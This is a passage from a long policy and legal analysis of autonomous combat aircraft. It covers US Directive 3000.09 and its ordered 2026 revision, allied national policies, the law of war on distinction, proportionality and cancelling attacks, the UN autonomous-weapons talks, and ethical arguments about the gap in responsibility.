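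Many missions would fall between those examples. If an ACP attacks an enemy fighter that is approaching the crewed aircraft but has not yet fired, the air force could call this interception of an attempted attack, but the argument weakens as the distance grows. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser still, because it omits the words "local defense" and does not require an urgent or saturation attack. Read literally, it could cover a supervised ACP that shoots at a distant fighter because the fighter threatens another ACP. The department added this exemption in 2023, widening the exceptions in the 2012 directive, even though it described the core of the policy as unchanged.

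An ACP with a human out of the loop needs senior approval for any lethal attack, including one in self-defence, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. Once approved, it can operate without a supervisor under the directive, provided that its use meets the other requirements.

Losing communications can change how much control a human has over an aircraft. If communications failed or degraded, the 2012 directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to attack only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate lost-link rule, but the result is much the same for semi-autonomous weapons because the definition still limits them to targets that an operator has selected.

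The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people intervene, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, an ACP that continues to attack after jamming has cut off its supervisor does not qualify as supervised and cannot use the defensive exemptions. It would have to either hold fire when the link failed or go through senior review. The department could answer that a weapon need only be designed to allow intervention and that no link works in all conditions. The strict reading fits the text better, but the point is open to argument because the directive does not state a plain rule.

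The requirement to end an attack or seek further input applies when a weapon cannot keep within the intended time, area and other limits, so it doesn't close this gap. An ACP that has lost its link may still be inside its assigned airspace with five minutes of permission left. If senior officials have approved unsupervised attacks on those terms, it can continue. It must stop when the permission expires, because it cannot receive an extension without a link.

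### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April goes further, according to NDTV, stating that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

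President Trump then gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum also requires annual reviews afterwards. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

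The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". An ACP would meet that definition if a pilot watched it and could stop its attacks, and might meet it if a commander could correct the software after a bad attack. The definition does not require a person to approve a target beforehand. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not order the department to drop it either.

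The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, and it is not publicly known whether the department has issued a revision. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain its reasons, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security matters.

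Changes to the exemptions and the lost-link provisions would matter most for ACPs. For example, if the defensive exemptions were extended to supervised attacks on offensive missions, an air force could field on-the-loop fighters without senior review. A revision could do this without changing the judgment standard that officials usually cite as evidence of human control.

The dispute over such changes has also involved the AI company Anthropic. AP reported that Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that its technology would not be used in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it in any way it deemed lawful. Anthropic sued over the resulting government restrictions, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

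### Gallego's objections and the response in Congress

On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the ordered revision. He warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians, and he doubted that 90 days was enough time to assess those risks (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

Gallego also wrote that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops in a country that hosts American forces, hoping that the host would then restrict American bases or flights. He asked whether the department had studied this threat and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He also asked about friendly fire, adversarial manipulation and the staff assigned to prevent civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. The week after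 he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not yet heard back.

Gallego had no draft to criticise, so he was objecting to what a revision might do. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That is a good reason to expect the military to be cautious about friendly fire, which would kill its own people. It is a weaker answer to Gallego's concern about civilians, and a commander might accept a less reliable weapon if the alternative were losing a battle. Horowitz still saw an opening for Congress to write the central role of people in decisions about force into law.

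O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep human authority over lethal force. NOTUS describes the Senate's bill as forbidding the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require reports to Congress on incidents. But it does not define the judgment it requires. If it passed in that form, a defence secretary would find the standard harder to remove, but applying it to an aircraft would be as difficult as it is now.

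Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy should not be too detailed because new technology could make it outdated within six months. This supports flexible rules about software and testing, but it has less bearing on whether a person must approve an attack, since that question does not depend on how the software works.

### Putting the rules into practice

Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project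 after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach those tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are weaker than the directive, which requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can enter service. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent 300 projects. Still, teams that have not planned for monitoring would have trouble passing the directive's review or would face pressure to seek a waiver.

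The directive also does not cover AI systems that are not part of a weapon. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three senior Democrats asked for investigations after public reports, still unconfirmed, that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, Iran. If such software sent a wrong target to a pilot, and the pilot passed it to a CCA, the error would have occurred before the steps that the directive governs most closely, and the CCA would still be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

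### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and other robotic forces that a four-star officer would lead. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and speed the adoption of cheap uncrewed systems. A team called Project Agincourt is to have it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

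The command does not yet exist in law, because Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command. The project's leaders planned to talk to Congress by the end of 2026 about the command's acquisition powers. In their memorandum of 30 November, they propose that the defence secretary delegate the powers he already has if legislation does not follow.

The new command's published mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces, and it does not change the rules on who may authorise an attack. Directive 3000.09 applies to every organisation in the department, so it would bind the command too. The command's influence is more likely to come from its demand for autonomous systems. If its success depends on fielding them in large numbers, it would have a strong interest in fast reviews and broad exemptions.

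### Britain

British policy, like American policy, depends on what counts as "appropriate". Since 2022, the Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports this requirement and the ministry's statement that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". The policy doesn't specify whether the person must approve each target, supervise the attack or set its limits beforehand.

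The scope of the promise about fully autonomous weapons depends on how they are defined. The withdrawn British doctrine that Watts criticised used such a demanding definition that, under it, the promise would rule out very little.

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) turns Britain's ethical principles for military AI into instructions for the people who develop, buy and use it. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Its directive part, which is mandatory within defence, requires teams to assess ethical risks and assign responsibility for AI throughout a system's life. JSP 936 covers AI generally, including office software, and sets no fixed point in an attack at which a person must act. It therefore has no close equivalent to the American categories, under which changing an aircraft's mode of attack can trigger a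 named approval procedure.

In May 2026 Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that the country must be able to remove the person from the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, adds that he meant exceptional cases and saw no conflict with government policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says British officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, but Britain's published policy contains no requirement that strict. Carns can reasonably argue that "appropriate" human involvement sometimes means none during an attack, provided that someone set the conditions earlier, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of involvement in a weapon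 that selects and attacks targets.

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, used more restrictive language. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, he told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on force. He said weapons that detect, select and attack targets must provide for human involvement. He also saw a use for autonomous weapons in areas where an enemy denies access. Jamming is likely in such areas, so Britain will have to decide whether human involvement before take-off is enough.

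Critics doubt that the public could tell whether human involvement had been adequate. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) points to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards in *Britain's military AI revolution*. Overton's later article, *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), adds that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. If so, the ministry would also have less evidence for judging whether human involvement had been adequate.

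### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye

France rejects "fully autonomous" lethal weapons but defines them narrowly. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee described the forbidden weapons as those that could change their own operating rules, including those for attacking targets, and act without any assessment by military command. The committee accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, under conditions that keep commanders responsible. An ACP that attacks a fixed class of aircraft inside a fixed area does not change its own rules, so the French prohibition might not cover it even if no person could stop it.

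In their 2021 coalition agreement, Germany's three governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons wholly removed from human control and promised to work for an international ban. They did not define how much control would be enough. Because the agreement was a political bargain and the coalition has since collapsed, it does not bind the present government.

The Dutch government uses the standard of "meaningful human control". In 2016 it accepted advice that people can exercise this control in a "wider loop", which includes choosing the target and the weapon and judging the likely harm to civilians before launch. A person who plans an attack this way may be unable to stop it later. The government would place that person in the wider loop, but if the weapon then selected its own targets, the person would be out of the loop in the usual sense.

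Türkiye's position is harder to establish because it appears to have published no rule comparable to Directive 3000.09. It abstained in 2023 on the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which the other five governments supported, but the abstention does not show what Turkish commanders may do.

| Country | Must a person take part? | At what point? | Is the rule binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
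| United States | Yes, with "appropriate" judgment, but not by approving each attack | No single point; it can be before launch | Yes, within the department; the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with "context-appropriate" involvement | Not fixed | JSP 936 is mandatory within defence; the wider policy is a government commitment |
| France | Yes, command must keep responsibility | When setting the mission and its limits; approval of each attack is not clearly necessary | Ministerial policy; the ethics committee only advises |
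| Germany | Yes, some human control | Not specified in the 2021 agreement | No, it was a political commitment |
| Netherlands | Yes, with "meaningful human control" | Planning before launch can be enough | Government policy, not a statute |
| Türkiye | Unclear | Unclear | No comparable public rule is apparent |

None of the five governments with a discernible position clearly requires a person to approve every attack. Their officials can promise human control without ruling out an attack after the aircraft's last contact with a person. Some of the European statements are several years old, and Semafor reported in June 2026 that other, unnamed NATO countries were debating whether to relax their limits.

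## What the law of war requires

A government at war must obey the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), whatever its own policy permits. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an ACP comes under the same rules as a rifle or a cruise missile. These rules place duties on states, commanders and soldiers, not on aircraft. When an aircraft chooses a target, the legal question is whether the people who sent it met their duties.

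### The rules on attack

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so shooting down an approaching fighter and bombing a depot are both attacks.

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to follow the principle of distinction. They must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use,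 and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A fighter or a missile launcher is military by nature. A house is normally civilian but can become a military objective if, for example, soldiers fire from it. If attackers are in doubt about whether a house is being used for military action, they must presume that it is not.

Article 51 also contains the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who had good reason to expect little harm has not broken the rule just because the harm turned out to be worse. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify.

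Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack they expect to be disproportionate. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack when the facts change.

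Much of this was written for war on land. Article 49 applies the detailed rules to air attacks on land targets and to any other fighting that may affect civilians on land. Other law governs most air combat over the sea, although Article 57 still requires all reasonable precautions there to avoid civilian losses.

### The United States and Türkiye

Thirty of NATO's 32 members are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Türkiye has not signed. Both countries are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists distinction, proportionality and precautions, including the duty to cancel an attack, among these rules. The United States has criticised the study's methods but accepts the basic principles.

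Türkiye's position is more guarded. At UN talks in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript published by the UN, its delegate said that wherever the draft text used "must", the term reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent that it already had those obligations. Accepting the wording did not mean that Türkiye recognised it as settled customary law. Türkiye did not say which precautions it considers binding, so its allies cannot assume that it interprets the duty to cancel an attack as they do.

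### Weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An ACP is unlikely to be unlawful in all circumstances, because an operator can aim it at a military target. Reviewers will find it harder to determine in which circumstances its use would be unlawful. For example, if engineers have tested the identification software only over desert, reviewers have little evidence of how often it would mistake a lorry for a launcher in a town.

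Updates add to this difficulty, because software that passed its review may behave differently after retraining. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The United States already requires a weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

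Lawyers disagree on whether customary international law requires such reviews. The United States has conducted them as a matter of policy since the 1970s, and Türkiye said in September that it would conduct them according to its own obligations. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its findings or let anyone else check them, so a government can say that an aircraft passed its review without revealing the conditions attached.

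### Judgment at activation or for each attack

No article of Additional Protocol I requires a person to approve each shot. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters assumed that these would be people. The dispute is over whether a single decision to activate a weapon can cover attacks on targets that nobody has yet seen.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war. They separated the law on weapons from the law on how people use them. They argued that even a weapon that could not tell a soldier from a civilian would have lawful uses in places with no civilians, such as a remote desert or the high seas. Elsewhere, its lawfulness would depend on whether the people who programmed it and chose where to send it made reasonable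 decisions given what they knew. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that software would soon be able to weigh military advantage in a fluid battle. They suggested that people could instead set a ceiling on civilian harm for each type of target and revise it as conditions changed.

Their argument also limits when a force may remove the supervisor. The duty to choose the means of attack carefully bars a force from using an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less risk to civilians. If an ACP with a working link and an attentive pilot would do as well militarily and kill fewer civilians, the air force must keep the pilot in or on the loop.

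The ICRC was more cautious in its May 2021 position. It argued that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or know exactly when and where the attack will happen, and may therefore be unable to make the judgments the law requires. It called for new binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, it wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person could exercise judgment and control over a specific attack. It also wanted effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time, which amounts to a human on the loop, at least where supervision is possible.

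In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) again recommended banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting the rest to military objectives by nature. A fighter aircraft would remain a permissible target, even though a missile would probably kill its pilot, because the weapon would be aimed at the aircraft. A house that soldiers were using would not be permissible, because it is a military objective only through its use.

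The ICRC and the two lawyers disagree more about how much one "attack" can include than about a short mission over empty ocean. If ten minutes of permitted firing inside a block of airspace is one attack, the commander can assess it once. But if each missile launch is a separate attack, a person must assess every launch, and nobody does when the human is out of the loop. The protocol does not define the size of an attack, but Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one objective. A commander therefore can't use one order to treat a district containing six launchers as a single target.

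Defenders of activation-stage judgment can point to cruise missiles, which may fly for an hour after the last human decision, yet no one considers them unlawful for that reason. But a person verified the cruise missile's target before launch. *Target Selection by Machines*, an essay on the duty to verify published by the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's law of war centre, treats selection as what separates autonomous weapons from those that only deliver force to a target a person chose.

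A US statement to the UN talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), illustrates the difference with one missile that an operator can either fire at an identified tank or send to find tanks by itself. In the first case a person has checked a particular object, but in the second they have checked only a description of a class of objects. In another statement the same day, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the US asked when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

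Whether a commander can rely on the software depends largely on evidence of how it performs where it will be used. A commander who knows that it mislabels one object in 10,000 over open water has some basis for relying on it there, but no comparable basis over a town where nobody has measured the error rate. The treaty requires the person who activates the weapon to know enough to make the judgment, but it does not support the view that a person must approve every shot.

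### Cancelling an attack when facts change

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The provision does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol says the duty applies mainly to those who carry out the attack, such as a pilot who finds that the target is not what the briefing described. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

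With a human in the loop, the supervising pilot has both at least until launch. A pilot on the loop has both only if notified of the attack early enough. If the human is out of the loop, nobody has the practical possibility.

Other parts of the article make it hard to argue that the duty never arises because nothing has become apparent to anyone who could act on it. That reading would also let a force reduce its legal duties by making sure that it learned less. The article begins by requiring constant care to spare civilians, and it requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so they must be able to justify choosing an aircraft that nobody can stop. The customary rule in the ICRC's study also applies to each party to the conflict rather than to an individual operator. If analysts at a command centre see a school bus approaching the target, the force knows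 about it, even if the aircraft has lost its link.

The importance of this duty grows with the time since a person last looked at the target area. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1% chance that civilians will enter the danger area around a target. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that the risk is constant and independent from minute to minute. The chance that civilians will have entered at some point is:

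1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of minutes

This gives about 2% after two minutes, 10% after ten and 45% after an hour. Permission to attack for an hour therefore requires much more confidence than permission for two minutes, even if the area was empty at the start.

Software could do part of the supervisor's job by breaking off an attack when the aircraft's sensors detect people close to the target, and it might react faster than a pilot with a poor image. Watts notes that Switchblade operators can wave off a strike if a civilian enters the combat zone. Engineers can anticipate that kind of event, but they would have more trouble programming an aircraft to respond to a ceasefire, or to a report that refugees thought to have left are sheltering in a barn. Without a communications link, the aircraft would not receive such news.

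### An enemy fighter over the open sea

Suppose a commander gives an ACP the kind of ten-minute permission described earlier, for one type of enemy fighter in an emptied block of airspace 200 km from the coast.

The law poses few obstacles here. The fighter is a military objective by nature, and its wreckage will fall into the sea, where the main risk is to a passing ship, so there is little civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. The commander still has to confirm that the airspace is closed, check for shipping and make sure that engineers have tested the software against airliners. A judgment at activation can then reasonably cover every attack in those ten minutes, as Schmitt and Thurnher's argument would allow.

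Surrender is harder to handle. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and Article 42 protects aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Pilots rarely surrender in flight, but some have tried to defect. A 2009 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare advises aircrew who want to surrender to say so on a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency. An ACP that does not monitor this channel, or cannot interpret the messages on it, could kill someone whom the law protects. Engineers could program it to hold fire after a recognised signal, but an enemy might fake the signal and then attack. The law forbids that too, but a commander would not want to rely on the enemy to obey it.

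Friendly fighters have less legal protection in this case than airliners. The principle of distinction protects civilians, so shooting down an ally by mistake does not violate it. An air force has strong reasons to prevent such mistakes, but legal reviewers who concentrate on civilians might give them too little attention.

### A mobile launcher near houses

Suppose the ACP is searching for a mobile air-defence launcher and finds it parked between houses at the edge of a town. Distinction is again fairly simple if the software has identified the launcher correctly, but proportionality is much harder.

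The value of destroying the launcher depends on events elsewhere. If twenty allied aircraft will fly past it in ten minutes, destroying it might save several crews. Suppose that, for this reason, the commander has allowed the ACP to attack any launcher if it estimates no more than two civilian deaths. The ACP then loses contact, and the raid is cancelled because of bad weather. The launcher is now much less of a threat, so two deaths may be excessive, but the ACP still applies the old limit.

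A fixed limit per strike also doesn't account for the total harm from several strikes. If the ACP finds five launchers and attacks them all, the expected deaths could total ten even if each strike stays within the limit. The first two strikes might open a safe route for the raid, and the last three might contribute little. A person who followed the whole battle could stop after the second. Engineers could program a lower limit for each additional launcher, but someone would have to predict in advance how the battle would develop.

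The number of people in the houses is also uncertain. An estimate based on average occupancy would be badly wrong if sixty people were sheltering in one cellar. A supervising pilot with a weak link and 17 seconds to decide might also miss them, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a lawful attack. Analysts with more time and information would be better able to judge. They could also wait, since the launcher may soon drive away from the houses, and Article 57 favours a less harmful method if one is feasible.

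A commander could avoid most of these difficulties by forbidding unsupervised attacks within, say, 500 metres of any building. This would make a judgment at activation easier to defend, but the enemy could then protect its launchers by parking them beside houses. The law tells defenders to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas, but an enemy's failure to do so does not remove the attacker's own duties. The air force would have to put a person back in control of attacks on those launchers or give up the attacks.

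### Limits that software can apply

Anderson argues that NATO's rules of engagement already contain limits that engineers can code into an ACP, including geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and collateral damage estimates. The two cases suggest how far such limits can satisfy the law of war.

| Limit | What software can do | What still needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
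| Zone and time | Hold fire outside set coordinates and hours | Whether the area is clear of civilians, and for how long |
| Protected sites | Compare a target's position with a list | Whether the list is current and complete |
| Safe distance | Measure the distance to the nearest mapped building | How far is far enough for this weapon and place |
| Civilian harm | Estimate deaths from blast effects and assumed occupancy | Whether the assumptions fit the situation |
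| Military advantage | Apply a value that a person set beforehand | What the target is worth now |
| Surrender | React to a few agreed signals | Whether an unclear signal is genuine |

Software is most useful where the law depends on something an aircraft can measure, but military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may change while the aircraft is out of contact. Coded limits can still make an aircraft more careful than the law requires, for example by ruling out attacks near any building. They are therefore safer when used to stop an ACP from firing than when used to authorize it to fire.

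The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to measure how well autonomous systems can follow ethical expectations. Its project, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. Anderson regards this as a way to turn qualitative legal and moral limits into measurable ones. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published results showing that a good score predicts lawful behaviour.

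Testers can easily score whether an ACP stayed inside its zone. Proportionality decisions are harder to score because experienced commanders and lawyers may disagree about whether a particular attack would be excessive. Where they disagree, a benchmark would measure agreement with whichever experts wrote the answers.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

If an ACP destroys a bus because its software misclassified the bus as a launcher, the operator, commander, state and manufacturer might each be responsible, but under different rules.

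An operator who approved the attack knowing the target was a bus could be guilty of a war crime. An honest mistake is usually not a crime, because such war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. With a human on the loop, prosecutors would have to blame the pilot for failing to act. This would be very hard if the notice arrived with a few seconds left while the pilot was dealing with another aircraft. With a human out of the loop, there may be no operator at the time of the attack.

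A commander can be directly responsible for sending an ACP into a crowded town knowing that it often mislabels vehicles. Schmitt and Thurnher rely on this direct responsibility to argue that removing the human from an engagement does not remove human responsibility. Commanders can also answer for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. This second doctrine does not cover an ACP's actions, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander who reasonably relied on properly tested software may therefore have committed no crime. If the reliance was careless, a disciplinary case for negligence might be possible.

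Criminal law has never guaranteed that someone is to blame for each civilian death. An ordinary missile's guidance can fail and kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible. Autonomy makes the problem larger because software selects the target as well as the path to it. Whether it is morally acceptable for nobody to be to blame for a killing is a separate question.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Article 91 of the protocol it must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Victims must show that the state broke a rule, but not that a particular officer intended the harm. A reasonable mistake about the target may not break a rule, and victims often have no court in which to sue a foreign military. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody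 was at fault, which would help victims but not punish anyone.

The manufacturer may know more about the software's faults than the air force does, but lawsuits over combat deaths are hard to win. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the United States and companies involved in making the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. American courts also often protect contractors when the government approved a reasonably precise design, the product matched it, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A manufacturer can also reasonably argue that the air force decided where to use the aircraft, though this argument is weaker if the company concealed a fault.

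All four kinds of responsibility depend on records of what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and what people knew. Without them, investigators might be unable to tell a software fault from a bad order. The December 2025 UN draft included a requirement that states have effective ways to investigate incidents. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators later removed references to explainability and traceability.

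### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The December 2025 draft did not require a person to approve each attack. It would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. An ACP with a human out of the loop could therefore have met these conditions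 over the open sea if it stopped attacking after ten minutes.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the report's characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on its intended purpose, whereas the American directive gives weight to intention. His explanation of a "specific group of targets" is closer to American practice, because it covers a formation that people have chosen but not a class of targets.

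The final text still requires human control and judgment, but the United States and Russia had other provisions removed. According to Human Rights Watch, these included references to predictability, reliability, design, development and ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement might have ruled out both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop arrangements for an ACP, but without it the text is compatible with both.

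States did not agree on what the remaining wording requires. Türkiye said that it should not be read as requiring constant direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia supported human control but said that states should decide its form. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute.

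The review conference ended on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to begin negotiating one immediately.

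The positions of Britain, France and Germany on a new protocol are unclear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one, but then lists these three and Türkiye among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Türkiye confirmed its opposition to a binding instrument in its September statement.

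The new mandate could produce a treaty, a set of voluntary guidelines or nothing. Supporters of a ban could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined it. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations.

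## Ethical arguments and surveys of opinion

Under the law of war, a civilian can be killed without anyone being to blame. Philosophers have argued since 2007 about whether that is morally acceptable when software chose the target, and whether a machine may choose whom to kill at all. Most have in mind a weapon that nobody can stop, so it is often unclear whether their arguments also apply to an aircraft with a supervisor on the loop.

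### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but it is hard to say who should face one here. The argument runs as follows:

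1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for this bombing if they disclosed the system's limits, or if it learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for it, because the orders did not determine what the aircraft did.
4. The aircraft can't answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
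5. It is therefore wrong to send such aircraft to war.

Sparrow thinks an army that declared commanders responsible would be punishing them for things they did not control. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be held responsible.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer aircraft than its conclusion suggests. He accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as for an artillery shell that lands off target. An ACP that applies fixed rules to one class of enemy fighter is much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's hypothetical bomber. An aircraft that revised its own aims from experience would be closer to the bomber, but nobody is proposing to arm one.

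Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue against the third premise using the comparison with children. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Someone who hands a learner the car keys and walks away is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent. By the same reasoning, a machine's partial autonomy does not excuse the people who arm it and send it out.

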